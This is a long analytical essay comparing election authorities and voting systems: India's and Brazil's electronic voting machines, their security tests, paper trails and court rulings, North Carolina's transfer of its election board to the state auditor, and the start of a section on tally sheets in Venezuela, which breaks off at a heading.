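The election authorities of India and Brazil helped to design their own voting machines and have used them in every national election for more than twenty years. They therefore cannot blame a supplier and an old set of rules, as Dutch ministers could when they gave up the Nedap machines. The Election Commission of India, an independent constitutional body, developed its machines with two state-owned companies. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) buys the hardware from private manufacturers but controls the design and the software. Suppliers' profits matter less here than they did in Georgia. The authorities have the most to lose, since an official who admitted that someone could rig the machines would cast doubt on every government elected with them.

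### What the machines fixed

Both authorities had good reason to be proud of their machines. When Indians voted on paper, gangs working for politicians sometimes seized a polling station and stuffed the ballot box, a crime known as booth capturing. Indian machines are designed to accept votes slowly, at most five a minute in early models and four in current ones, so a gang has to hold the station for longer and risk meeting the police. The officer in charge can also end voting by pressing a button.

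The commission introduced the machines over several years. *The Impact of Electronic Voting Machines on Electoral Frauds, Democracy, and Development* (Debnath, Kapoor and Ravi, 2017) uses the differences in timing to measure the machines' effect, comparing results across 164 state elections between 1976 and 2007. In 1999 the commission put machines in 45 of India's 543 parliamentary constituencies, and most state elections in the same places over the next year or so used them too. Each state votes on its own five-year schedule, so when a place switched depended largely on the electoral calendar.

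The official number of voters fell by about 3.5% when voting machines arrived, and the drop was almost twice as large in the three states where the commission most often ordered repeat polls. Rejected ballots nearly disappeared. In surveys, people with little schooling were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have been able to vote with the machines, which suggests that most of the missing voters had never existed. Nationally, ruling parties' chances of re-election barely changed, but they fell by 23 percentage points in the states with many repeat polls.

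Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The commission picked its first constituencies partly for their good roads, and the surveys covered very few elections that used paper ballots. Debnath and colleagues also credit the machines with a fall in murders, which seems a large effect to attribute to a change in how people vote. Still, the main results are consistent with one another, and they suggest that the machines hurt incumbent parties in the places where cheating had been worst.

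In Brazil the problem was that voters had to write a candidate's name or number on the ballot, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998 a voter in São Paulo state had 1,265 candidates to choose from for the state legislature alone. On the machine, the voter types a number on a keypad like a telephone's, sees the candidate's photograph and presses a button to confirm. If no candidate has that number, the machine displays a warning.

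Brazil did not have enough voting machines for everyone in 1998, so it gave them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above that cutoff with otherwise similar ones just below it. In state legislature races, about 78% of paper votes were valid, and the machines raised this share by 12 percentage points. The gain was about 15 points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was low. There was no such gap between the two groups in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

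Fujiwara then examined whether politicians responded to their new voters. As the machines spread, states raised the share of their budgets that went to health care by 3.4 percentage points, uneducated mothers had more check-ups during pregnancy, and fewer of their babies were underweight. This part of the study relies on differences in timing among only 27 states, so it is less certain than the first. But the health of better-educated mothers' babies did not change, as one would expect if poorer voters had gained influence.

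Neither benefit required the machines to be paperless, since a machine with a printer can still limit the rate of voting or show a photograph. The two studies are good evidence that the machines were better than the paper ballots they replaced, but they are not evidence against adding a paper trail. Neither study could have detected tampering with the machines themselves.

### A machine that officials called infallible

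The Indian machine is a very simple computer that runs on a battery. The voter presses a button next to a candidate's name and party symbol on one unit, and a cable carries the choice to a second unit, which sits on the poll workers' table and stores the vote. In 2010 a set cost about $200 and kept no paper record.

In August 2009 India's election commission declared its faith in the machines' "infallibility". The following April the chief election commissioner called them "perfect". Two expert committees had approved the machines, in 1990 and 2006. *Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2010) reports that neither committee saw the source code and that none of the members appeared to have any background in computer security. The committees relied on presentations by the manufacturers. P.V. Indiresan, who sat on both, compared doubting the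 machines to making Sita, a heroine of Hindu epic, walk through fire to prove her virtue.

Wolchok and colleagues carried out the first rigorous independent study. The team included Hari Prasad, an engineer from Hyderabad, and two veterans of earlier disputes, Alex Halderman from the United States and Rop Gonggrijp from the Netherlands. An anonymous source gave them a machine used in real elections. The researchers built a display board that looked like the original but showed false totals on counting day. They also built a small device that clipped onto the memory chips and rewrote the stored votes, which the machine did not protect with even basic cryptography. An attacker could have weeks to use it between voting and counting.

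The simple design supported both sides' arguments. Nobody could spread a virus from one Indian machine to the next, as researchers had done with Diebold's, so an attacker would have to open the machines one at a time, which makes national fraud very hard. But a few dozen machines might decide a close local race, and the commission's seals and guarded storerooms protect least against the insiders who look after them. Prasad had some reason to think the danger was real. In 2009 representatives of a regional party offered to pay him to fix elections, and he refused.

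An official of the commission publicly debated Halderman in Washington that August, in *Panel on Indian Electronic Voting Machines (EVMs)* (Hall, Indiresan and colleagues, 2010). But less than two weeks later, police arrested Prasad at his home and questioned him about who had supplied the machine. He spent seven days in custody, as Halderman reported in Princeton CITP's *Electronic Voting Researcher Arrested Over Anonymous Source*.

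The police were investigating the theft of government property, and the machine may well have been stolen. It is not clear how far the commission was behind the arrest. But the authorities offered no lawful way to take a machine apart. Gonggrijp's Dutch group could borrow or buy Nedap machines from municipalities, and nobody was jailed for it. In 2017 the Indian commission invited political parties to try to hack its machines, but did not let them alter the internal circuits, as the 2010 attacks had done.

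### Five machines in each segment

Although the commission had called its machines perfect, it began testing printers in 2011. In October 2013 India's Supreme Court ruled that a paper trail was an "indispensable requirement of free and fair elections" and told the government to pay for one. The court praised the commission's cooperation. By the general election of 2019 every polling station had a printer.

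After the voter presses a button, a slip with the candidate's name and symbol appears behind a window for seven seconds, then drops into a sealed box without the voter touching it. The usefulness of this paper trail depends on how many boxes officials open.

At first officials opened one box in each assembly segment, the area that elects one member of a state legislature. In 2019 a group of opposition parties asked the Supreme Court to order them to open half of all boxes. The court ordered five per segment, mainly because the existing staff could handle that number without much delay. That year officials checked 20,687 machines, or about 2% of the total.

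Critics object that nobody chose the number five by working out how many machines must be checked to detect tampering. An average segment has about 250 polling stations. If someone had altered the machines at five of them, a random check of five stations would find at least one altered machine only about 10% of the time. If the machines at 25 stations had been altered, the chance would still be 41%. The number is also the same whether a seat is won by a landslide or by a few hundred votes, whereas a risk-limiting audit checks more ballots when the margin is small.

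The commission's defenders also cite a 2019 calculation by the Indian Statistical Institute. It found that if 479 machines drawn from the whole country all matched their slips, it would be practically certain that fewer than 2% of India's machines were faulty. The commission checks more than forty times as many. The calculation is correct, but it applies to the country as a whole, and India elects its parliament in 543 separate contests. Two percent of the machines would be about 20,000, far more than anyone would need to change the result in several close seats. The present check is therefore quite good evidence against a widespread fault but weak evidence about any particular seat.

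### The 2024 ruling

In 2023 the Association for Democratic Reforms, a nonprofit that campaigns for cleaner elections, asked India's Supreme Court to order a count of every slip. Its lawyers also suggested returning to paper ballots, or letting voters hold the slip and put it in the box themselves. They did not accuse the Election Commission of cheating. Two judges refused all three requests in *Association for Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2024), a week after voting began in that year's general election.

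Justice Sanjiv Khanna gave several reasons against a larger check of the paper slips. The slips are small pieces of soft, sticky thermal paper that are slow to count, so checking more of them would delay results and take twice the staff. People counting by hand also make mistakes, and some might cheat. Khanna relied most on the commission's record. Officials had checked 41,629 randomly chosen machines against their slips and found one mismatch, at a polling station in Andhra Pradesh where someone had forgotten to delete the practice votes. Candidates had obtained another hundred recounts since 2017, and all of them matched.

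The record is the best of these reasons, and delay is a weaker one. Indians who voted on the first day in 2024 waited more than six weeks for the count to begin, so another day or two would have made little difference. Khanna also noted that only 26 voters had ever formally complained that the slip showed the wrong name, and that officials had found all of them mistaken. But a voter who complains must sign a declaration and can be prosecuted if it is false, which would deter most people.

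The commission also argued that the machine cannot favour a party because it has no information about which button belongs to which candidate. The counting unit records only button numbers, and the order of candidates differs from seat to seat. This is a good argument that code planted in the factory could not favour a party. It became a little weaker when printers were added, since engineers have to load names and symbols into them from a laptop about two weeks before the vote. Khanna accepted that this step could not alter the printer's program, but still ordered officials to seal the loading devices and keep them for 45 days.

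Khanna's other order lets candidates who finish second or third request a check of the memory in 5% of the machines in each segment, to see whether anyone has altered the program. They must apply within seven days and pay the cost, which they get back if there was tampering. The engineers who inspect the machines work for the companies that made them. The check also goes against Rivest's maxim because it tests the machines rather than the result. Counting the slips already in the boxes would test the result directly.

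The German court required the state to show that citizens could check the count, whereas the Indian court required critics to show that something was wrong. Khanna called repeated challenges based on suspicion "execrable and undesirable". The Indian standard is hard to meet when most of the boxes of paper slips are not opened.

The second judge, Dipankar Datta, went further and took the suggestion of paper ballots as a sign of the association's bad faith. He wrote of "vested interest groups" trying to belittle the nation's achievements and added, "Any such effort, or rather attempt, has to be nipped in the bud." He acknowledged, though, that the association's earlier work had improved Indian elections. Two months before, the same court had sided with the association and struck down a scheme for anonymous political donations.

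### Who chooses the commissioners

The Indian courts' trust in the commission matters more because the commission is not plainly independent of the government. For decades the government alone chose its members. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should advise on appointments until parliament passed a law on the subject. Parliament passed its law that December and replaced the chief justice with a minister whom the prime minister picks, which gives the government two of the three votes. In March 2024 the court refused to suspend the law, and two new commissioners took office under it shortly before the general election.

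This creates an opportunity for capture but does not yet prove it by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The law gives the opposition a seat it did not have before 2023, though that seat carries no power to block anything. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) also lost its parliamentary majority in 2024, in an election that its own appointees helped to run. Still, the law made it harder for the losing side to trust the commission's members, and a commission that asks people to take its word needs that trust.

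For the limited memory check, the commission first proposed casting practice votes on a machine, which does not reveal whether anyone has altered its program. The petitioner in *Sarv Mitter versus Election Commission of India* (2025) asked the Supreme Court of India for a procedure that would examine the original memory, as the 2024 ruling required. In February 2025 the court told the commission not to erase or reload anything during a check, and in May it accepted a revised procedure, under which the manufacturers' engineers still inspect the machines.

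The public can now see less in other ways. In December 2024 a High Court ordered the commission to hand over video from polling stations in Haryana. Eleven days later, on the commission's advice, the government changed the rules to stop the public from inspecting such recordings. In 2025 the commission told officials to destroy footage after 45 days unless someone had challenged the result. It said people were misusing the videos to spread falsehoods. Voters also have a fair claim to privacy.

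The courts have been more willing to examine the machines when a candidate can point to a specific error. In August 2025 the Supreme Court had its own staff recount the machines from a village election in Haryana and reversed the result, almost three years after the vote. Apparently the machines had counted correctly and officials had mixed up the totals. Paper ballots have also made a small return. In January 2026 the commission that runs local elections in Karnataka, a state governed by an opposition party, announced that Bengaluru would elect its city councils on paper ballots. That commission is separate from the national one.

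Indian parties have mostly judged the machines by whether they were winning. In 2010, when the BJP was in opposition, some of its leading figures were among the loudest critics. One of them, G.V.L. Narasimha Rao, wrote a book against the machines and later became a BJP member of parliament. The BJP has defended the machines since it took power in 2014, while the Congress party, which governed when Prasad went to jail, has begun to question them.

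### Brazil's court and its public tests

Brazil concentrates even more power in its electoral courts. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) and the regional courts below it oversee the entire election process, according to the Washington Brazil Office's *International Observatory on Brazil’s 2026 Elections*. They write the detailed rules, run the vote and decide disputes about it. At least three of the TSE's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, which hears challenges to election law. A Brazilian who thinks the machines are unsafe must therefore complain to the courts that run them, and then to a court with some of the same judges.

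Brazil's voting machines have covered the whole country since 2000 and do not connect to the internet. When voting ends, each machine prints its totals, and poll workers post a copy on the wall. Anyone can photograph these sheets and add them up, so falsifying the national sum would be very hard. But the sheets show only what the machines' software counted. The Washington Brazil Office notes that nobody has documented fraud in the system, but the machines keep no paper record of individual votes.

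The TSE has been more open than the Indian commission in one respect. Since 2009 it has regularly invited outsiders to attack the machines in public. In 2012 a team led by Diego Aranha, a computer scientist then at the University of Brasília, broke the secrecy of the vote. Each machine shuffled its list of votes so that nobody could match them to the order in which people voted. But the shuffle depended on the machine's start time, which the machine printed on a public document. Aranha's team used that time to put the votes of a simulated election back in order.

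Aranha returned with another team in 2017. They found an encryption key in the software, used it to unlock the cards that install programs on the machines, and ran their own code. They changed the text on a voter's screen and tampered with the machine's log. They were working on altering votes when their time ran out. The TSE said it fixed the flaws before the 2018 election, and there is no sign that anyone exploited them.

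These tests improved the machines, and the TSE deserves credit for holding them. But the court chose the participants, approved their plans in advance and gave them only a few days, limits a real attacker would not face. On election day the court also runs parallel tests in front of cameras. Rivest worried that malicious code might recognise such tests, and in 2022 the court partly addressed this by having real voters unlock a few dozen of the test machines with their fingerprints. According to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), foreign observers could attend the audit ceremonies and the preparation of the machines in 2026. These measures make cheating harder, but they don't allow anyone to recount an election.

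### Why judges rejected printed votes

Brazil's Congress has voted for paper records several times. After a trial in 2002, the TSE reported paper jams and long queues, and Congress dropped the idea the next year. It passed a new requirement in 2009, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2013. In 2015 Congress passed another, overriding President Dilma Rousseff's veto by large majorities. The Supreme Court suspended that law in June 2018, four months before an election, and struck it down in 2020.

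The judges worried mainly about secrecy. If a printer jammed, a poll worker might have to open it and would see how somebody had voted. A blind or illiterate voter might need someone else to read the slip. The 2009 law had also called for a code on each printed vote, which someone might use to trace the vote to the voter. The printers would also have cost roughly 2 billion reais, and the TSE saw little benefit in them.

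These difficulties are real, especially in a country where local bosses used to buy votes and check that voters had delivered them, but they are problems of design. India has more voters who cannot read, and its printed slips stay behind glass so that nobody can take them home. A better law could have dropped the code and set rules for jammed printers. It is hard to tell how much the judges' closeness to the TSE affected them. Many of them sincerely believed that printed votes would bring back the fraud that the machines had ended.

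### A president against the machines

Jair Bolsonaro, then a congressman, wrote the 2015 requirement. In 2018 he won the presidency on the paperless machines, then spent much of his term attacking them. In 2020 he said he had proof that fraud had denied him a first-round win in 2018, but he never produced it. In July 2021 he promised to present evidence in a live broadcast, but he showed old internet videos and conceded that he could not prove anything.

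Bolsonaro's allies put a constitutional amendment for printed votes before the lower house that August. On the day of the vote, tanks and other military vehicles drove past Congress. The amendment received 229 votes to 218, well short of the 308 it needed. Many parties that had supported printed votes in 2015 now opposed them. The TSE's president, Luís Roberto Barroso, had lobbied their leaders, and some legislators feared that Bolsonaro wanted the paper mainly to demand endless recounts.

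Before the 2022 election Bolsonaro summoned foreign ambassadors to hear his complaints about the machines. He alleged fraud for months, "without evidence" according to SBS, and then narrowly lost to former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The leaders of both houses of Congress accepted the result the same night, Fortune (2022) reported. Bolsonaro's party then asked the TSE to throw out the runoff votes from all machines made before 2020, which were more than half of the total. It did not challenge the same machines' votes from the first round, when it won more seats in Congress than any other party. The court rejected the request and fined the party's coalition about 23 million reais. In January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

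Bolsonaro demanded a paper record of votes even though he was the incumbent president and had won office on the machines. This is awkward for any simple account of entrenchment, which would predict that politicians in office protect the machines that elected them and that outsiders demand an independent record. But he was behind in the polls for much of 2021 and 2022, and a president who expects to lose can benefit from a result that nobody can prove. The machines' lack of paper ballots helped him, because Brazil's election authority, the TSE, could answer him with tests, logs and its reputation but could not offer to recount the votes in front of him.

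A paper record might not have stopped Bolsonaro from making false claims about the machines. Georgia's hand count in 2020 did not end such claims in the United States, but it gave officials and judges stronger evidence than their own assurances. Bolsonaro's campaign also did lasting harm to the case for paper in Brazil, because it became hard to ask for a printed record without seeming to side with him. Aranha's team had reported flaws in the software but had never claimed that anyone stole an election.

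In June 2023 the TSE barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 over the meeting with the ambassadors, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. He had plainly abused his position, but the TSE, which ran the machines, had punished a politician for what he said about them. His rivals later sought similar punishment for his son Flávio, who was the main opponent of Lula, the incumbent president. In July 2026 the party federation that includes Lula's Workers' Party complained to the TSE about Flávio's statements on the machines, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *PT aciona TSE contra Flávio Bolsonaro sobre urnas eletrônicas* (2026). It asked for a fine of 30,000 reais for each post, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PT entra com ação no TSE contra Flávio Bolsonaro por informações falsas* (2026).

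### The October 2026 election

Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round on October 4 with about 47% to Lula's 45%. Lula won the runoff three weeks later by 51.79% to 48.21%, according to the official count in Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Bolsonaro said it was "impossible" to recognise the result and called for its annulment.

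This time the main complaint was about extended voting hours. At 5:01 p.m., just after polls were due to close, Supreme Court judge Cristiano Zanin, once Lula's defence lawyer, extended voting until 7 p.m. at the request of Lula's coalition, which reported bus shortages in some cities. The order covered only polling stations that were still open, so not all voters got the extra two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign had also asked for more time, in places hit by floods and power cuts, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026). Election officials admitted "difficulties" and said that Brazil had never had such an extension, according to Europa Press' *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales y anuncia que pedirá la anulación* (2026).

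Extending voting was a bad decision to take at the last minute, and Zanin was a poor choice of judge to take it, but it could not have changed who won. The TSE counted 34,393 votes after 5 p.m., according to Sputnik Brasil's *TSE confirma que menos de 35 mil votos foram registrados durante prorrogação* (2026), and Lula led by 4.4 million, according to Imirante's *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição* (2026). Even if every late vote had gone to Lula, they would have accounted for less than 1% of his lead. The TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, also said that the extension had not affected the result.

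Donald Trump nonetheless claimed that Bolsonaro had "a big lead" in the first round and that "communists don't give up power once they get it". The lead was about two points, in a vote held on the same machines. Bolsonaro soon dropped the idea of annulment because of legal obstacles and instead sought to have the court disqualify Lula's ticket, according to Correio do Povo's *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste de pedir anulação da eleição* (2026). VEJA's *O ‘terceiro turno’ entre Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no TSE* (2026) reports that the TSE still had 18 cases between Lula and Bolsonaro to decide at the end of October.

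### Asking for a count and asking for another result

Parties in office have defended the machines in India and attacked them in Brazil, and each time it suited them. But the motives of people who ask for an audit are a poor guide to whether the request is reasonable, because those most willing to pay for lawyers and experts usually have something to gain. Looking hard at who was asking led Justice Datta to treat a nonprofit that had accused nobody of fraud as a threat to the nation. The Indian parties that went to court in 2019 hoped to win an election, but their request was reasonable, and the check became five times larger because of it.

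Critics' demands help show whether they want an honest audit. Before the votes were counted, the Association for Democratic Reforms asked officials to count the slips in every constituency, so it could not know which party a count would help. Jair Bolsonaro's party waited until he had lost, then challenged only the round and the machines whose removal would have made him the winner. An honest critic specifies a record and a way of checking it, applies the check to the seats he won as well as the ones he lost, and accepts that the machines may have been right. He should also be willing to say beforehand what result would satisfy him. Bolsonaro's 2015 law would have met most of these conditions, but his conduct as president did not meet them.

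An election commission that trusts its machines loses little by letting outsiders examine them freely and count a sample of paper vote records large enough to settle a close race. India could start such counts almost at once, since it already prints and stores a slip for every vote. Brazil would first have to fit printers to more than half a million machines and pass a law that its Supreme Court would accept.

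## North Carolina's transfer of control over its election board

North Carolina settled its argument about paperless voting machines in 2005, when the legislature required a paper record of every vote. The year before, a machine in Carteret County had run out of memory and lost more than 4,400 votes. Voters now mark paper ballots by hand or use ballot-marking devices, and officials hand-count a random sample after each election. Since 2016, the state has been fighting over who appoints its election board.

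### What a state election board decides

No national body runs elections in the United States. States write most of the rules and counties handle most of the administration, usually under a state board or an elected secretary of state. North Carolina's five-member State Board of Elections chooses four of the five members of each of the 100 county boards. The state board decides which voting machines counties may buy, enforces campaign finance law, rules on disputed ballots and certifies results.

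The state board also chooses a county's early-voting plan when the county board cannot agree unanimously on sites and hours. In November 2026, voters cast about 64% of the votes for US Senate at early-voting sites, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *November 03, 2026 General Election Results by Contest* (2026). Those sites accounted for 70% of the votes for the Democrat, Roy Cooper, and 57% of those for his Republican opponent, so both parties have reason to care where the sites are.

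A ruling on disputed ballots can matter even more. In 2024 Allison Riggs, a Democrat, kept her seat on the state Supreme Court by 734 votes out of 5.5 million. Her opponent, Jefferson Griffin, asked the board to throw out more than 60,000 ballots, about 80 times the margin. He challenged voters with incomplete registration data and some who had voted from overseas (Supreme Court of North Carolina, *Griffin v. North Carolina State Board of Elections*, 2025). The board, which then had a Democratic majority, dismissed his protests, and he went to court.

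### Six attempts to take the board from the governor

For more than a century the governor appointed the state board, and the governor's party held three of the five seats. Republicans won the legislature in 2010 and kept this arrangement while a Republican, Pat McCrory, was governor. Cooper beat him in November 2016, and the legislature passed its first plan to change the board the next month.

| Date | Plan | Outcome |
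|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Eight members, half chosen by the governor and half by legislative leaders | A trial court struck it down |
| April 2017 | Eight members, four from each main party, whom the governor would pick from party lists | The state Supreme Court struck it down in January 2018 |
| Early 2018 | Nine members, one of them from neither main party | A trial court struck it down |
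| November 2018 | A constitutional amendment for an eight-member board chosen from legislative leaders' nominees | 61.6% of voters rejected it |
| 2023 | Eight members, all chosen by the legislature | A trial court blocked it |
| December 2024 | Five members, all chosen by the state auditor | In force since May 2025 |

The plans for an eight-member board would have ended the governor's majority, but an evenly split board can deadlock. In North Carolina, a deadlock over early voting can leave a county with a single site.

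In November 2024 voters elected another Democratic governor, Josh Stein, and a Republican auditor, Dave Boliek. They also ended the Republicans' supermajority in the legislature, which had let them override the governor's vetoes. Before the new members took their seats, the legislature put the transfer into a Hurricane Helene relief bill, as Carolina Public Press reported. Cooper vetoed the bill, and the legislature overrode him. The law ended the existing board members' terms two years early and let the auditor name the chair of every county board. No other state has an auditor oversee its elections, according to ProPublica.

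### The legal arguments

Governor Stein based his case on the state constitution, which vests "the executive power" in the governor and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. In 2018 the state Supreme Court had held that the governor needs enough power to appoint, supervise and remove the officials who carry out this duty. Stein argued that the 2024 law left him with no such power over elections, and that it did not matter who had received it.

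The legislature replied that North Carolina deliberately divides executive power among ten separately elected officials, including the governor and the auditor. WUNC (2025) noted that the constitution says the auditor's duties "shall be prescribed by law" and doesn't mention the election board. The earlier rulings had also expressly left open whether legislators could move a task from the governor to one of the other nine officials.

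Both positions could be made to look absurd. Justice Richard Dietz, a Republican, pointed out that if only the governor could execute the law, the Commissioner of Agriculture might have to stop running the State Fair. At a later hearing, Stein's lawyer said the legislature's theory would let lawmakers put the same commissioner in charge of elections, Ingram reported.

Dietz called the question close, which seems right. He thought the answer should depend on whether running elections fits an auditor's core work. Checking elections for irregularities plausibly does. But an auditor normally checks whether agencies run by others obey the law, and here he would also be checking an agency whose leaders he had appointed. Justice Anita Earls, a Democrat, said more bluntly that "no one calls their accountant to protect their right to vote."

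### How the law took effect in 2025

On April 23, 2025, a three-judge trial court struck down the law by a 2–1 vote. A week later, an unnamed panel of the Court of Appeals, without giving reasons, let the law take effect the next day while the appeal continued. Within 24 hours, Boliek had appointed three Republicans and two Democrats from lists that the parties supplied, according to WTVD's *NC auditor names elections board members after judges let law stand* (2025).

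Stein asked the Supreme Court of North Carolina to intervene. Three weeks after the new board took over, the court refused by five votes to two, along party lines. The majority in *Stein v. Berger* (2025) said it was not deciding whether the law was constitutional, but added that the trial judges had misapplied precedent. One of the five was Phil Berger Jr., whose father led the state Senate and was a defendant in the case.

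Dietz agreed with the result but criticised how the Court of Appeals reached it. Courts usually issue such orders to keep things as they are during an appeal, but this one had changed them. Still, the new board was already hiring staff, and he thought reversing the transfer "would create quite a mess". Pierson's account of increasing returns usually involves years of investment, but here three weeks were enough to make reversal disruptive.

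The Court of Appeals did not rule on the law itself until September 16, 2026, when two Republican judges upheld it and a Democrat dissented. The majority wrote that any of the ten officials could do the job because "policy preferences have no role in the administration of election laws" (Saksa, 2026, *North Carolina appellate court OKs Republican lawmakers’ scheme to maintain GOP control*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the eight years legislators spent trying to move the board. Stein took the case to the state Supreme Court in October.

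### What the new board did

The dispute over Riggs's seat was unresolved when the Court of Appeals let the law take effect. Stein said the "only plausible explanation" for the order was to let a new board try to overturn her win, according to NCLCV's *Appeals Court Order Flips Control of NC Elections Board*. On May 5 a federal judge ordered the board to certify the original count, Griffin conceded, and the board certified Riggs. This is only weak evidence of the board's restraint, since the federal order left it little choice.

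The board's Republican majority replaced the executive director with Sam Hayes, who had been the House speaker's lawyer. The board also asked roughly 100,000 voters to supply identification numbers missing from their registrations, after the US Justice Department sued over the same gap that Griffin had used to challenge votes. Federal law calls for these numbers, so the request had a reasonable purpose, even if it worried the voters he had challenged.

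Other decisions split the board along party lines. It repeatedly refused an early-voting site at North Carolina A&T, the country's largest historically Black college. It also restricted absentee voting and made it easier to reject ballots. Saksa, writing for Democracy Docket, an outlet founded by a leading Democratic election lawyer, describes these decisions as an effort to make voting harder, especially for minorities. That motive is an inference, unlike the votes themselves, which are a matter of record. A board can refuse a campus site for ordinary reasons, such as cost or another site nearby.

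There is better evidence of party pressure on the counties. In July 2026 Dallas Woodhouse, who had been Boliek's liaison to the county boards, resigned from the auditor's office as more details emerged of how he had pressed the boards over their early-voting plans (Michels, 2026, *NC auditor's former liaison resigns amid furor over pressuring county elections board*).

The November election went better than many of the board's critics had feared. Technical problems delayed the first results by at least 45 minutes, but turnout reached 53.8% of registered voters, up from 51.1% in the 2022 midterms. The new rules may still have deterred some voters, since turnout also depends on how much people care about the races. On November 24 the board voted 5–0 to certify every result except two still under recount (Eastwood, 2026, *N.C. Officials Certify Election Results*).

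Cooper won his Senate race by more than 800,000 votes, so no ruling on disputed ballots could have changed the winner. Two US House races were a much better test of the board's Republican majority, which certified Democratic wins over sitting Republicans by 258 votes in the third district and 330 in the fifth.

### Governors of both parties had controlled the board

Republican leaders defended the transfer, saying the board had always been partisan. Berger, the Senate leader, accused Stein of clinging to a "partisan stranglehold" on it, Courthouse News reported. He had a point, since governors of both parties had appointed a majority from their own side. Boliek kept the same three-to-two split. The old arrangement also invited abuse. In 2016, when McCrory's appointees controlled the boards, Woodhouse, who was then running the state Republican Party, urged Republican members of county boards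 to limit early voting. The system Cooper and Stein were defending gave Democrats the majority.

This is a good argument against letting a governor control elections, but it applies equally to an auditor who runs for office as a Republican. It also doesn't explain the timing. Under the old rule, both parties knew before an election that whoever won the governorship would appoint the board. In 2024 legislators chose the new appointing official after they knew who had won each office. Their six plans had little in common except that each took power from a Democratic governor. India's parliament also favoured the government when it changed who chooses election commissioners, but it at least made the change before the next election.

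By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, the legislature's intent and the means it used are unusually clear. The evidence that policy then moved away from the public interest is mixed. Party-line votes on access to voting support that conclusion, while a unanimous certification of close Democratic wins counts against it.

### What partisan local officials do to results

Many American counties elect the official who runs their elections, often called a clerk, on a party ticket. *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2024) tests whether these clerks help their parties. It uses data on 5,880 clerk elections held in 1,313 counties across 21 states between 1998 and 2018, and compares counties that narrowly elected a Democrat with counties that narrowly elected a Republican. These counties should be alike on average in everything except the clerk's party.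 Comparing all counties with Democratic clerks to all those with Republican clerks would mislead, because Democratic clerks tend to serve in places that vote Democratic anyway.

They then measured how far the Democratic share of each county's vote in the next presidential election differed from what past results predicted. In their main estimate, electing a Democratic clerk changed that share by 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. Three other versions of the calculation gave 0.3, 0.0 and −1.1 points, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Turnout barely differed either. Clerks of both parties provided similar numbers of polling places and rejected similar shares of provisional ballots, which people cast when officials still need to check their eligibility.

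Fear of losing the next election does not seem to explain this. Clerks in Indiana who could not run again gave their party no more help than when they could, though that test covered only 66 counties. Ferrer and colleagues thought it more likely that clerks of both parties agree on much of how to run an election, and that their decisions have little effect on who wins. People often switch to another way of voting when one becomes harder. Earlier research in North Carolina found that voters whose polling place had moved often voted early instead. That makes moving polling places less worrying, but a board that controls early voting could restrict that option too.

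### Why a small average can still decide an election

The study is good evidence that most clerks do not noticeably tilt elections, but it could not detect very small effects. Its main method could reliably detect a shift of 1.7 percentage points. Moving 368 votes from Riggs to Griffin would have changed the winner of their race, a shift of less than 0.007% of the total vote and about 250 times smaller. Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out small effects that decide close elections, or large ones in a few places, and that their results do not cover state officials.

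A clerk's bias affects one county, and a Republican clerk's bias may offset a Democrat's elsewhere, but a single ruling by a state board applies to all 100 counties. Clerks make most of their decisions before anyone votes, whereas the board rules on protests when it already knows the margin and can often guess which side the disputed ballots favour. Board members answer to the official who appointed them, while a clerk answers to the county's voters.

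In the third district, the Democrat, Raymond Smith, won by 258 votes overall and by 512 among the provisional ballots that officials counted. He would have lost if they had rejected all of those ballots. The county boards that accepted them had Republican majorities, as did the state board that certified his win.

A hand count of the accepted ballots would not have revealed a biased decision to reject the others. Officials keep rejected provisional ballots, so a court could review them. But someone who gave up on voting because the nearest early-voting site was too far away leaves no ballot to review.

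## Tally sheets in Venezuela and Kenya

In Venezuela and Kenya, every polling station produces its own signed result, and party witnesses may keep a copy. Anyone who collects enough copies can add up the national vote without trusting the election authority's total. Venezuela's opposition did this in 2024 and showed that President Nicolás Maduro had lost, but the authority said he had won and he stayed in power. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election because the commission that ran it could not back up its result, even though nobody had shown that the declared winner had lost.

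### The sheet that a Venezuelan machine prints

Venezuelans have voted on touchscreens since 2004. In 2024, a voter unlocked the machine by pressing a thumb to a fingerprint scanner. When the voter picked a candidate, the machine stored the vote and printed a paper slip, which the voter checked and dropped into a box.

After the polls closed, poll workers and party witnesses signed the screen with their fingers. The machine then printed a tally sheet, called an *acta*, with each candidate's votes and images of the signatures. The sheet also had a digital signature, a QR code that let a phone read the totals, and a hash, which is a number calculated from the machine's stored votes that would change if anyone altered even one of them. The machine connected to a network to send its results to Caracas only after printing the first sheet, so nobody at headquarters could adjust that sheet to fit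 a different national total.

Poll workers then drew lots to choose some of the machines, opened their boxes and counted the slips in front of anyone who wanted to watch. According to the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), the rules called for this check on about 55% of the machines that year, whereas Indian officials check about 2%. The slips make the system software-independent, and people can count them or add up tally sheets without technical training, which is close to what Germany's Constitutional Court demanded.

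The national count was much less open. On election night only three officials could see the votes as they came in. Party representatives could see how many machines had sent results, but not the results themselves. Publishing the results by polling station was a separate step that the officials could skip, as they had in 2017 and in a 2023 referendum.

### The council and the petition list

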